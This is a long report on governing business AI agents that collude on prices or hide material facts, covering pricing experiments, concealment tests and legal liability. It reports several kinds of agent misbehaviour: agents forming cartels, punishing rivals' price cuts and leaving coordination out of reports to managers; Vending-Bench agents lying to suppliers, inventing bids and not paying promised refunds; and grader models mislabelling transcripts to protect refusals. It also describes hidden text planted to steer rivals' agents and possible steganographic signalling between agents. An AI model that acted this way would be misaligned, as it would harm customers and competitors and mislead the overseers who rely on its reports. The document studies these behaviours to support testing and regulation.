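# Governing AI agents that collude or conceal information in business: antitrust, disclosure, auditing and liability

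## What business AI agents do, and what collusion and concealment mean

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending offers, with little human direction. Firms use agents to answer customers, process refunds, buy supplies and set prices. Agents can cause two kinds of harm that competition and consumer law exist to prevent: the agents of rival firms may settle on high prices together, and an agent may withhold a fact that a customer, a trading partner or its own firm needs. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom now have to govern this software with rules that legislators wrote with people in mind.

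### Agents and the parties around them

A chatbot answers a question and leaves the user to decide what to do next, whereas an agent goes on to act. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the UK regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications. In *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), the DRCF describes a loop in which an agent breaks a goal into steps, carries them out through other software, stores the results in memory and plans again.

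A hotel chain might put an agent in charge of its room rates. A manager types in a goal in ordinary words, such as earning more from rooms that would otherwise stay empty. The agent retrieves the chain's bookings and the rates that rival hotels show online, picks a rate for each night, posts it on the booking sites and records how many guests book. It repeats these steps every hour, and nobody at the hotel approves the individual prices.

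Few firms give an agent that much freedom over everything it does. The DRCF ranks systems on five levels, from a tool that does only what a person asks to an autonomous actor that manages resources and improves itself. In March 2026 it placed most practical deployments on the second and third levels. Assistants, on the second level, propose steps and wait for approval. Operators, on the third, complete one bounded job, such as an expense claim, once a person has authorised it. The German insurer Allianz, for example, uses seven specialised agents to gather evidence on a claim for spoiled food and process it. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, similarly describes agents as working mostly in customer service, sales and internal processes, where firms can keep the task narrow and pass hard cases to staff.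 These descriptions may already be out of date. By July the letter that opens PYMNTS's *Agentic AI & Antitrust* (2026), an issue of the journal *Antitrust Chronicle*, listed negotiating, purchasing, pricing and contracting among the tasks agents can increasingly do for firms and consumers.

Several parties are involved with the hotel's agent. The developer is the company that trained the model on which the agent runs. The vendor, if it is a different company, sells or hosts the finished pricing tool. The deployer is the hotel chain, which uses the agent in its business, and the user is the manager who gives the agent its instructions. The counterparty is the buyer, either a guest or a travel company that buys rooms in bulk and may well use its own agent. When something goes wrong, each of them can blame another, which the DRCF calls the "many hands problem". The developer never sees the hotel's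 prices, the vendor may not know what the manager typed, and the hotel has no practical way to inspect the model.

### Collusion, with and without an agreement

Collusion, on the usual definition given by Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, is a coordinated departure from the rules by several parties who gain at the expense of others. Among sellers it normally means keeping a supracompetitive price, that is, a price above the level that independent competition would produce. Sellers can do this explicitly, by talking to one another. They can also do it by tacit coordination, in which each seller watches and answers the others' prices and nobody agrees to anything. (Lawyers also call this tacit collusion or conscious parallelism.)

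Rivals can keep prices high without communicating. Suppose two online shops sell the same phone charger, which costs each of them £10, to 100 customers a day who buy wherever it is cheaper. Both charge £15, split the customers and earn £250 a day each. If one shop cuts its price to £14, it takes all 100 customers and earns £400 a day until its rival responds. If the rival's manager takes a week to notice, the cut brings in an extra £1,050. But if the rival has software that matches the cut within a minute, both shops sell 50 chargers a day at £14 and earn £200, which is £50 less than before. Either owner can work this out alone and decide to keep the price at £15.

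According to Idowu and colleagues, collusion tends to last when a few sellers interact repeatedly and can see what the others do, barriers to new sellers are high, and sellers can detect and punish anyone who stops cooperating. Besides reacting quickly, pricing software helps with this detection and punishment. It also reacts without anger and, unlike some managers, isn't deterred by the prospect of a fine or prison sentence.

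Fast pricing is not suspicious in itself. Visible prices also help customers find the cheapest seller, and automation can lower costs and make it easier for new firms to enter. Researchers have run experiments on whether pricing agents reach prices above the competitive level, and the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes a young field with no overall consensus.

### Four ways software can keep prices high

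Regulators still classify collusion involving software using the four scenarios in *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (Ezrachi and Stucke, 2017). From the first scenario to the last, people decide less and less of what the software does.

In the simplest kind of collusion, people form the cartel and software carries it out. Trod and GB eye both sold posters and frames on Amazon's UK website. GB eye also supplied Trod, which complained by email that GB eye was undercutting it. The two then agreed not to undercut each other unless a third seller was cheaper, according to the CMA's *Amazon Marketplace online sellers fined £160k for price-fixing*. An internal GB eye email described the aim as to "put prices up and share the sales". The CMA's *Online sales of posters and frames* records that each firm configured its own repricing software to follow the agreement. The two stayed in contact to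 deal with problems in the software. The arrangement began by March 2011 and lasted until at least July 2015. In August 2016 the CMA fined Trod £163,371. GB eye was not fined because it had reported the cartel and cooperated, and Amazon was not involved. The software was far simpler than an AI agent, since it applied settings the sellers had chosen, and the agreement would have been just as illegal if staff had changed every price by hand.

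A hub-and-spoke arrangement connects rivals (the spokes) through a common third party (the hub), often a pricing vendor. RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to property managers. Stucke (2023), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, cited a figure that the software priced 8% of all rental units in the country. Buying pricing software is not unusual for a landlord, but it becomes a concern when many competing landlords buy the same product and it uses competitively sensitive information from each of them. Such information is non-public data, such as planned prices, that reduces rivals' uncertainty about one another. Landlords who never communicate with each other may then raise rents in parallel, because the software draws on data from all of them.

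Ezrachi and Stucke called their next scenario the predictable agent. For example, three online shops that sell the same chainsaw might each set up their own software to follow any rival's price rise and match any cut within seconds. The shops don't contact each other, and no vendor links them. But people still choose each shop's strategy, and they can foresee that the other shops will probably do the same and that the price will then settle at a high level.

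In the autonomous scenario, which Ezrachi and Stucke named the digital eye, the same shops replace those settings with an agent whose only instruction is to maximise profit within the law. By trial and error, the agent may learn the policy that the designers of the predictable agent wrote by hand, which is to follow price rises and punish price cuts. The shops' staff may know that high prices are one possible result, but they cannot predict whether or when the agents will reach them, or how long they will last. In 2017 this was largely speculation about self-learning algorithms. Language models have since made it easy to hand pricing to an agent with one sentence of instruction, which is why the CMA now warns businesses that agents could learn to coordinate without being told to.

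### Concealment and its victims

An agent that deals with people and firms also decides what to tell them. Concealment means withholding material information, telling a misleading half-truth or making a false statement. Information is material if knowing it would probably change the other party's decision.

Suppose an office-supplies company's sales agent has product data showing that a certain printer works only with the maker's own, expensive ink. Recommending the printer without mentioning the ink restriction is silence. Writing that ink for the printer "starts at £9", which is true only of a tiny starter cartridge, is a half-truth. Writing that any brand of ink will fit is a false statement.

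Whether the agent's silence is lawful depends on who is buying. If the buyer is a consumer, it is probably unlawful. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells firms to give customers what they need for an informed decision and to train agents to avoid misleading them "both through what they do and do not say". A shopper who would have picked another printer had she known about the ink has a good complaint. If a company orders 200 of the same printers from the same agent, the seller may usually keep quiet, because English contract law puts no general duty on a commercial seller to volunteer unwelcome facts and leaves a business buyer to ask its own questions. There are exceptions for certain trades and relationships. Half-truths and false statements can bring liability in either sale. An agent that serves both kinds of buyer through the same chat window therefore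 needs some way to tell them apart.

An agent can also mislead the firm that deploys it. A purchasing agent might report that an order is on schedule although the supplier's last message announced a delay, and managers would then plan production around parts that will arrive late. An agent can mislead a regulator too, for instance by leaving the main reason for a price increase out of its records. A consumer's own agent may mislead her as well. The CMA discusses the risk that such an agent is not a "faithful servant" and steers its user towards products that suit her less well but earn someone else more money.

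Many apparent cases of concealment will be errors. Language models sometimes make up facts, and an agent cannot pass on a fact it never received. The customer is no better off when the cause is error, but the remedy differs. To correct an error, the firm may need to give the agent better data, whereas stopping concealment may require changing what the agent does with the data it has.

### Why existing law strains

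Competition authorities mostly pursue companies, but Ezrachi and Stucke write that the law considers illegal conduct "through a 'human' prism". An authority normally has to show an agreement or understanding between firms, and it often uses evidence of people's intent to interpret ambiguous conduct. Evidence of both agreement and intent becomes scarcer from the first of the four scenarios to the last. The table gives Ezrachi and Stucke's 2017 assessment.

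| Scenario | Evidence of agreement | Use of evidence about intent | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software carries out a human cartel | Strong | Limited | Illegal without proof of market effects |
| Hub-and-spoke | Mixed | Clarifies the purpose and likely effect | Illegal without such proof, or only after a court weighs harms and benefits |
| Predictable agents | None | Shows motive and awareness | Possible under US law on unfair practices or EU law on abuse of dominance |
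| Autonomous systems | None | None to be had | Unclear |

Attribution means treating an agent's act or knowledge as that of the firm that uses it. Regulators take this approach. The CMA holds a business responsible for its agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The European Commission's guidelines, quoted in *Agentic AI* (Prompers, Ford and colleagues, 2026), likewise treat an algorithm as remaining "under the firm's control". Attribution establishes whose act a price rise was, but not whether the firms colluded. If everything the agents of two hotels did counts as the hotels' own conduct, then one hotel raised its rates and the other followed. This is parallel pricing, which is not unlawful without an agreement or knowing coordination between the two.

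The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, suggests that authorities may instead need to look at how a firm designed, governed and supervised its agent. Prompers and colleagues, competition lawyers, expect the test to be whether the firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented what happened. Idowu and colleagues point out that investigators can trace a human cartel to particular people, but that it is extraordinarily hard to tell which part of a model or its training led to coordination. A penalty may then fall on a firm for behaviour it never programmed. How strict this test is depends largely on whether "could have predicted" means foreseeing coordination by this agent in this market, or just knowing that agents sometimes coordinate, which almost every deployer has been warned about by now.

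Concealment is harder to address under some laws than others. Rules against fraud depend on whether somebody knew the truth and meant to deceive, which makes them hard to apply when the fact was in a database that an agent could search but no employee had read. Consumer protection law is easier to apply because the CMA looks mainly at the effect on the customer's decision, and an accidental omission can mislead a customer as much as a deliberate one.

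### When agents coordinate and do not report it

A single agent can both collude and conceal. A pricing agent may send its manager a weekly summary that reports the new prices and the higher margin but leaves out that it keeps the price high because the rival's agent follows every rise. Communication between agents could be even harder to notice. The CMA raises the possibility that agents learn to coordinate through steganography, which means hiding one message inside another, so that a routine note about delivery times also carries a signal about next month's price. The DRCF adds that a network of agents can cause harm even when each agent looks harmless when examined alone. People can also hide messages deliberately. Prompers and colleagues describe competitors who plant invisible text in documents they publish regularly, so that one another's agents read it and raise prices by a set percentage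 on a set date.

In the poster case, GB eye's staff knew about the cartel, wrote emails about it and eventually reported it in return for immunity. When agents coordinate without telling anyone, the firm has no guilty employee to come forward, and the authority may find no emails. The firm may have the agents' logs, which can be far more detailed than anything cautious sales directors would put in writing. But the logs are useful only if the firm kept them and they record what the agents actually did.

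A body governing these agents must first measure whether they collude and test whether they hide material facts. It must then decide whether a given case involves an unlawful agreement, what rule should apply to high prices when there is no such agreement, and what firms must disclose and to whom. Finally, it must arrange audits, detect and prove breaches, and decide who pays.

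## Measuring whether pricing agents collude

Researchers mostly test pricing agents for collusion in simulated markets, because those are the only markets where they can calculate the competitive price. If two real shops both charge £15 for a phone charger, an investigator may not know their full costs, and nobody knows how many chargers each would sell at prices it has never tried. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the costs and the demand.

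### How a test works

In the usual test, two firms sell similar products and each has an agent that sets its price. Every round, both agents name a price at the same time and a formula gives each firm's sales. Each agent then sees both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. After a few hundred or a few thousand rounds, the researcher averages the last ones and compares the result with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, neither firm could earn more in that round by changing its own price alone (economists call this a Nash equilibrium). The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge. The collusion index shows where the agents' profit lies between the two:

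Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when the agents' profits are at the competitive level and 1 when they are at the monopoly level. It is negative if profits fall below the competitive level, for example in a price war.

Many studies use the same two-firm market, which economists call a logit market after its demand formula. Each product costs 1 to make and has a quality of 2. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the share of potential customers who buy from firm 1 is

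q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The 1 at the end stands for people who buy from neither firm. The 0.25 sets how sensitive buyers are to price, and a smaller number would make them switch more readily. If both agents charge 1.70, e^(0.3/0.25) is 3.32, so each firm sells to 3.32/7.64 of the potential customers, or 43.5%. With a margin of 0.70, each firm earns 0.304 per potential customer.

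| Price both firms charge | Customers, each firm | Profit, each firm | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 47.1% | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 43.5% | 0.304 | 0.71 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 36.5% | 0.337 | 1 |

At a price of 1.70, buyers pay about 15% more than they would under competition. That price is halfway between the competitive and monopoly benchmarks, but it gives the firms 71% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Some studies use prices instead of profits in the formula, which would give 0.50 here, and others report the percentage rise in price, so figures based on different measures are not directly comparable.

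Each firm also has a reason to undercut. If firm 1 cuts its price to 1.57 while its rival stays at 1.70, firm 1's profit rises from 0.304 to 0.321 and the rival's falls to 0.235. A high price lasts only if something keeps the agents from undercutting, and the index doesn't show what that is.

### From Q-learning to language models

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used this market to show that software can arrive at high prices by itself. Its agents used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been after each recent combination of prices. The program tries prices at random, but less often as the table fills up. According to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), the agents ended with prices above the competitive level and answered a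 price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) reports a collusion index of 0.86 for Q-learning agents trained in the same game.

Sceptics doubted that any firm would use a Q-learning agent, because it needs a long and costly training period and competitors can then easily exploit it. Language models have both problems to a lesser degree, since they come already trained and can handle many settings. Fish and colleagues therefore put GPT-4 agents into Calvano's market for 300 rounds. Each agent received its cost, the last 100 rounds of results and the notes it had written for itself in the previous round. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention cooperation or price wars, or that the rival was also software.

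The researchers compared two wordings of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one, they told the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability". In the other, they pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. A compliance officer would probably have approved either prompt. Both produced prices above the competitive level. With the profitability wording, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. With the undercutting wording, the price averaged 1.69, and the reported profits imply an index of about 0.55. When the researchers asked the agents with the profitability wording whether a lower price sells more, they consistently answered yes, so they already had the information in the other prompt.

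The result has survived several changes to the test. Prices stayed high when demand varied at random, when one product was better than the other and when the two firms used different wordings. In that last case the agent with the undercutting wording charged less than its rival and earned more. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the profitability wording. The average price was 1.79, about a fifth above the competitive level, and profits imply an index of 0.43. (The index can be lower than in the worked example despite the higher price, because profits fall when the two firms charge different prices or overshoot the monopoly price.)

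Other models behave very differently. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) scores nine model families for collusion in two-firm markets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98, GPT-5 scored 0.56, and every open-source model scored below −0.4, which means destructive price competition. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.72 with one prompt and 0.02 with another. These averages come from as few as six runs, but the gap between prompts suggests that a model has no collusion score independent of its instructions.

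Competition authorities can run such tests themselves. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann of the Brazilian competition authority CADE tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 in a market with a competitive price of 6 and a cartel price of 8. Prices settled above 6 although nobody had told the agents to collude. The results differed between English and Portuguese prompts, so an authority should probably test an agent in the language firms will use with it.

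### Agents that communicate or share a model

Fish's agents could signal to each other only through prices. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also tried a private channel in a pricing game described in its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Between three and eight agents bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the first round one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One would expect to find ordinary cartel conversations like this in the logs if firms let their pricing agents message one another freely. Fish and colleagues point to a similar outcome in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business.

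Anthropic then removed the private channel, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because sellers of identical goods also match prices when they compete hard. The post also doesn't report the price level or the number of runs.

Anthropic's explanation is that agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices. In a separate experiment, 18 of 30 agents building a game gave their branch of the code the same name. If rival sellers all use one popular model, their agents might raise prices together for the same reason.

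*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) develops a theory of two sellers that rely on the same model for price recommendations. The model has an internal tendency to recommend high prices, which retraining changes over time. Output fidelity measures how closely the recommendations follow that tendency. When fidelity is below a critical threshold, prices always end up competitive. Above the threshold, either competitive or collusive pricing can persist, depending on the model's initial tendency. Firms generally like software that gives consistent answers, so they may set fidelity high for reasons unrelated to their rivals.

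Infrequent retraining makes this worse. When a developer retrains less often, each batch of data is larger, so the random results that might have tipped the market towards competition average out. The range of initial leanings from which either outcome is possible is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch halves the range. Even in the collusive state, the model sometimes recommends a low price, which would help a seller deny wrongdoing.

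Nobody can yet say whether commercial models are above the threshold. Fish's experiments provide no evidence on this, because the researchers kept the agents' queries out of later training. To find out, a regulator would have to ask developers whether they train on their business customers' pricing sessions.

### What brings prices down

Most experiments pair an agent with a copy of itself. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) instead varied the agents, using the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. They set each agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit, and either gave it the rival's past prices or withheld them.

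| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data, one with less | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning agent with fixed behaviour | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
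| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A short-sighted seller takes the immediate gain from undercutting, so its rival has less to gain by holding its own price up. A seller that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot reliably detect and punish a cut. Two short-sighted agents priced at about the competitive level. But when Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, the average price hardly moved. Telling agents to be somewhat impatient may therefore have little effect on prices, although a short horizon does affect them.

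When the agents ran on models of different sizes, the larger model led, the smaller one followed, and the price ended almost as high as with two equal agents. Adding a third seller did not help either, although economists would normally expect more sellers to mean lower prices. The fall from 22% to 7% is also less reassuring when measured by profit. If both firms in the worked market above charged 22% over the competitive price, the index would be about 0.91. It would be 0.49 at 10% and 0.36 at 7%.

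What a firm lets its agent see may matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents priced near the monopoly level when they saw both firms' full price history and set a new price every round. The researchers then changed one feature at a time, with five runs for each change. Asking for a range of prices with probabilities, rather than one price, made no real difference. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the index, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. When the agents saw only a summary of their own results and set prices for 50 rounds at a time, the index fell to 0.13.

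Keeping rivals' prices from an agent may not prevent high prices if another agent can still see them. Bichler and colleagues also ran a market in which one agent saw everything, the other did not see its rival's prices, and all customers bought from the cheaper seller. The better-informed agent kept returning to a high price. The other learned from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much, and it earned 71% of the profit. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, against a competitive level of at most 0.13 and a ceiling of 0.36. This was a single run. In single runs with more sellers, three fully informed agents ended at 0.26 and four ended at the ceiling. Together with Keppo's high price for three sellers, these runs are a reason not to assume that any particular number of competitors will keep prices low.

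In *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, published by the consultancy Keystone, Bagaria, Wai and colleagues tested GPT-4o and o3-mini with the same prompt and market that had produced near-monopoly profits for GPT-4. They ran each model eight times for 3,000 rounds. Prices gradually fell to the competitive level, although GPT-4o sometimes failed to reach it. The team suggests that more capable models compete harder.

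The GPT-4o result is hard to interpret. When GPT-4o was the only seller, it found the monopoly price in just a third of runs, and an agent that cannot find the most profitable price on its own may charge low prices by mistake. Fish and colleagues therefore required a model to perform well as a monopolist before they would use it. The o3-mini result is stronger because that model always found the monopoly price. But GPT-5.2, which is newer than both, still charged about a fifth too much, which fits badly with the idea that better models compete harder.

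The length of the runs may explain part of the disagreement. o3-mini needed 500 to 700 rounds to reach the competitive price, while Fish stopped every run after 300. If high prices do fall to the competitive level after 500 rounds, a shop that reprices hourly would reach it in about three weeks, but one that reprices daily would overcharge its customers for more than 16 months.

### Whether agents punish price cuts

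Prices may stay high because rivals punish price cuts, as in the phone-charger example, or without any punishment, for instance because an agent always charges twice its cost. A regulator who sees only the prices cannot tell which is happening.

Fish and colleagues found some signs of punishment. They reset GPT-4 runs to an earlier round and replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agent then charged 0.039 more on average. They also found that agents tended to lower their price after a rival lowered its own. Tran and Yu object that this second pattern is weak evidence of punishment. In this market, a firm that maximises only its current profit will also match 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut, because the cut changes its own best price. Tran and Yu reproduced the pattern with an agent told to care only about the current round.

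Another test is to force a price cut and see how the rival responds. Researchers copy the whole market at some point in a run, including the agents' notes and the random numbers still to come. In one copy they make an agent cut its price for one round, say from 1.81 to 1.63, and leave the other copy alone. Any difference between the two copies in what the rival does next must come from the cut. If the rival also drops to 1.63, it has matched the cut in full.

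Q-learning agents clearly passed this test for punishment. They responded to a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the agent that cut first lost money. Of nine language-model agents that worked from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a firm maximising current profit would have matched only 37% of it. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

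Several of the other agents seem to have been reacting to the size of the numbers in their prompts. Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, which leaves the economics unchanged, but the price index moved for six of the seven agents they tested this way. Many agents wrote about price wars but only GPT-5.2 retaliated, so the agents' writing was a poor guide to their behavior.

The researchers also trained small models to set prices. Some trained against an opponent that copied their last price, and others against an opponent that kept undercutting them. When each agent then played its own copy, both kinds charged about twice their cost and earned around 1.5 times the competitive profit, so nobody could have told them apart from prices and profits alone. The agents trained against the copycat ignored a 10% price cut, so undercutting them was profitable. Those trained against the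 undercutter usually matched the cut, but this reliably made undercutting unprofitable in only four of nine training runs.

People disagree about how much the cause of high prices matters. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers whatever process inside the model produces them. They are right about the harm, but the remedy depends on the cause. If an agent overcharges by default, a rival can profit by undercutting it, and the firm using the agent may gain from a better prompt. If the agents punish price cuts, a seller that tries a lower price will lose money and return to the old one, so competition is much less likely to bring prices down.

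Tran and Yu's evidence on this is early. They mostly tested small and mid-sized open models, and GPT-5.2 was the only commercial model they tested on pricing at high reasoning effort. Bichler and colleagues do not claim that the high prices in their markets were stable against undercutting. Other researchers use regret, the profit an agent gave up by not charging a better price. Regret can be calculated without copying the market.

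### Evidence from real markets

The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examined German petrol stations. As Keppo and colleagues report, it found that pricing software raised margins only when all the local competitors had adopted it. If the software had just helped a station predict demand or time its purchases, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. The finding therefore suggests that the software weakened competition between stations. The finding also fits Keppo's experiments, in which prices were lower when different kinds of software faced each other.

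The study does not show how the stations' software kept margins up, and that software was not a language model. Petrol prices are also unusually easy to coordinate, because petrol is almost identical from one station to the next and each station displays its price on a large sign. A seller of office furniture, with hundreds of products and negotiated discounts, would find it much harder to follow a rival's prices.

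*The Rise of AI Pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study that covers many industries. According to Fish and colleagues, it found that AI pricing jobs have grown more than tenfold since 2010 as a share of all pricing jobs, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. These findings show that the technology is spreading, but they are weak evidence of collusion. Markups can also rise because software is good at charging more to customers who are willing to pay more, and firms that hire AI specialists may have been doing well already.

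Field evidence is even more limited for language-model agents. Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such deployments were too recent to have produced public data at scale. Authorities are in a better position than academics to gather evidence, because many can compel firms to disclose their costs and the date an agent began setting prices. They could then compare margins before and after that date, both in markets where one seller switched to an agent and in markets where all did.

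### What simulations leave out

The number of sellers normally stays fixed throughout a run, whereas in a real market high prices attract new ones. Entry might break up coordination among Q-learning agents, since they fit their behaviour to the rivals they trained with, and *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes their high prices as fragile when a new rival appears. Language models adapt much faster. Bichler and colleagues had one compete against a simple repricing rule that raised its price after every sale and lowered it when it sold nothing. From the third round, the agent charged exactly the same price as the rule. Both made sales, so the rule kept raising its price, and by round 21 they had reached the highest price the market allowed. A newcomer with basic repricing software might end up charging high prices in the same way.

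Simulated buyers follow a formula, so they either buy at the current prices or go without. Real customers may wait for a sale, stock up when prices are low or ask for a discount, and a large company can invite bids for a year's supply. Sellers are far more tempted to undercut each other for such a contract than for a single round's sales. Buyers whose agents compare every seller may also switch more readily than simulated buyers do.

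Costs in the standard market never change. In practice, a rival may cut its price because its supplier did, and an agent that treats this as undercutting could start a price war by mistake. Changing costs also make it harder to tell whether a high price is collusive, because two firms that raise prices together may both be paying more for the same materials. When Fish and colleagues varied demand at random, prices stayed high, but the variation was small and costs remained fixed.

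Finally, the agents in these tests compete against other software, while many real sellers still have people who set or approve prices. People differ from one another more than copies of a model do. Fish and colleagues cite Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), who found that managers with weaker cognitive skills set lower prices and got into more price wars. One such manager might keep a whole local market competitive, and replacing her with an agent could end that competition.

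## Testing whether an agent hides material facts

To test whether an agent conceals information, a researcher has to know what the agent knew, and the surest way is to give it the fact herself. The fact should be material, and disclosing it should hurt the agent's sale or its record, so that the agent gains something by keeping quiet.

### Planting a fact and counting the answers

Suppose a shop's sales agent is selling a cordless drill whose battery, according to the product data, often stops holding a charge after three months. A second model plays a customer who wants a drill that will last for years, which gives the agent an obvious reason to mention the battery problem. If the agent hasn't mentioned it by the time the customer is ready to pay, the customer asks whether the drill has any known problems, and then asks about the battery. Afterwards the researcher checks the log to confirm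 that the agent retrieved the product data, because an agent that never saw the data did not conceal the problem.

The results of 200 such conversations might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| What the agent did | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed the defect unprompted | 120 | 60% |
| Admitted it only when asked | 50 | 25% |
| Denied it when asked | 30 | 15% |

The rate of unprompted non-disclosure is (50 + 30) / 200, or 40%. The rate of false denial is 30 / 200, or 15%. The two need separate figures because a false denial can create liability to any buyer, while silence is mainly a legal problem when the buyer is a consumer.

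In the test, every customer who had not heard about the battery asked about it. Real customers ask less often. Out of 1,000 customers, the agent leaves 400 uninformed. If only a quarter of those ask, about 38 of the 100 who do get a false answer. Adding the 300 who don't ask gives about 338 people who reach the checkout without knowing about the battery. Nearly nine in ten of them heard no lie, so a firm that searched its transcripts only for false statements would miss most of the harm.

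Half-truths are hard to classify using the table. For example, an agent asked about the battery might truthfully say that the battery has a one-year warranty. The researcher should decide before the test how to classify such answers. A sensible rule is to count an answer as a denial if it would lead an ordinary customer to think the battery was fine.

Researchers often use another model to sort the conversations, and this grader needs testing too. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, showed models transcripts in which an agent had refused an instruction, and asked them whether the agent had complied. In one version, the prompt said that developers would use transcripts marked non-compliant to discourage such refusals in future models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of calls, against 3% when the prompt reversed the consequence. A stricter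 definition of compliance cut the error rate to between 7% and 23% across the Claude models. The researchers had picked refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so a grader would probably make fewer such errors when labelling a drill. Still, it takes little effort to define each category narrowly, leave out what will happen to the results, and have a person reread a sample.

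### Customers and suppliers

Most of the published evidence on commercial agents comes from looser tests, in which researchers don't plant a fact but read the transcripts for lies. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests agents on running businesses, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for one simulated year. The agent buys stock from suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and its score is its bank balance at the end. In a second version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

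Behaviour differs a good deal between models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers Opus 4.8 and its predecessors, and Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers its successor in June. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) is a press account of Claude Opus 5. The latest results, from September, are in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

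| Model | Deception | Price coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview | Lied about paying refunds | Formed cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None found | Formed cartels, but less often |
| Claude Fable 5 | Invented a lower quote from another supplier | Proposed cartels to rivals |
| Claude Opus 5 | Invented supplier bids, ignored refunds | Made truces and broke them |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | Deceived suppliers | None |

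Collusion and concealment evidently need not occur together. Opus 4.8 fixed prices, once raising the price of its main drinks by about 34% after agreeing to do so with rivals, but Andon Labs found no instance of it lying to anyone. The three September models lied but did not fix prices. A firm therefore cannot infer from a clean collusion test that its agent is honest with suppliers, or from a clean honesty test that it does not collude.

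The September results include both silence and false statements. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. Grok 4.7 hid that it had received duplicate shipments, and had written this down as its policy. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, which is wrong but is not deception unless it also misled the supplier about payment.

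Some of the earlier lies affected a decision. According to the website Claude World, Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer and bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, but it had been buying from competitors. It got a 40% price cut because of the claim.

The refund cases are less clear. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a customer who bought an expired Snickers bar. Opus 4.6 agreed to a refund but later decided not to pay because every dollar counted. If the agent meant to pay when it agreed, it broke a promise, and then concealed its decision by letting the customer go on expecting the money. A log that records when the agent decided not to pay can establish whether it meant to pay when it agreed.

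Lying did not reliably make money. Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers but averaged only $9,235, less than Opus 5. Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, but the reasons Andon Labs gives have little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine mostly empty.

Training an agent to increase sales can lead it to misrepresent products even when nobody asks it to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The customers chose pitches that made products sound better, and some of those pitches were untrue. The simulated customers never used the products, whereas real customers can return a product and leave a bad review. But a firm that retrains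 its agent on its most successful sales chats may get a similar result, because sales appear in the data immediately and complaints appear months later.

### Trading partners

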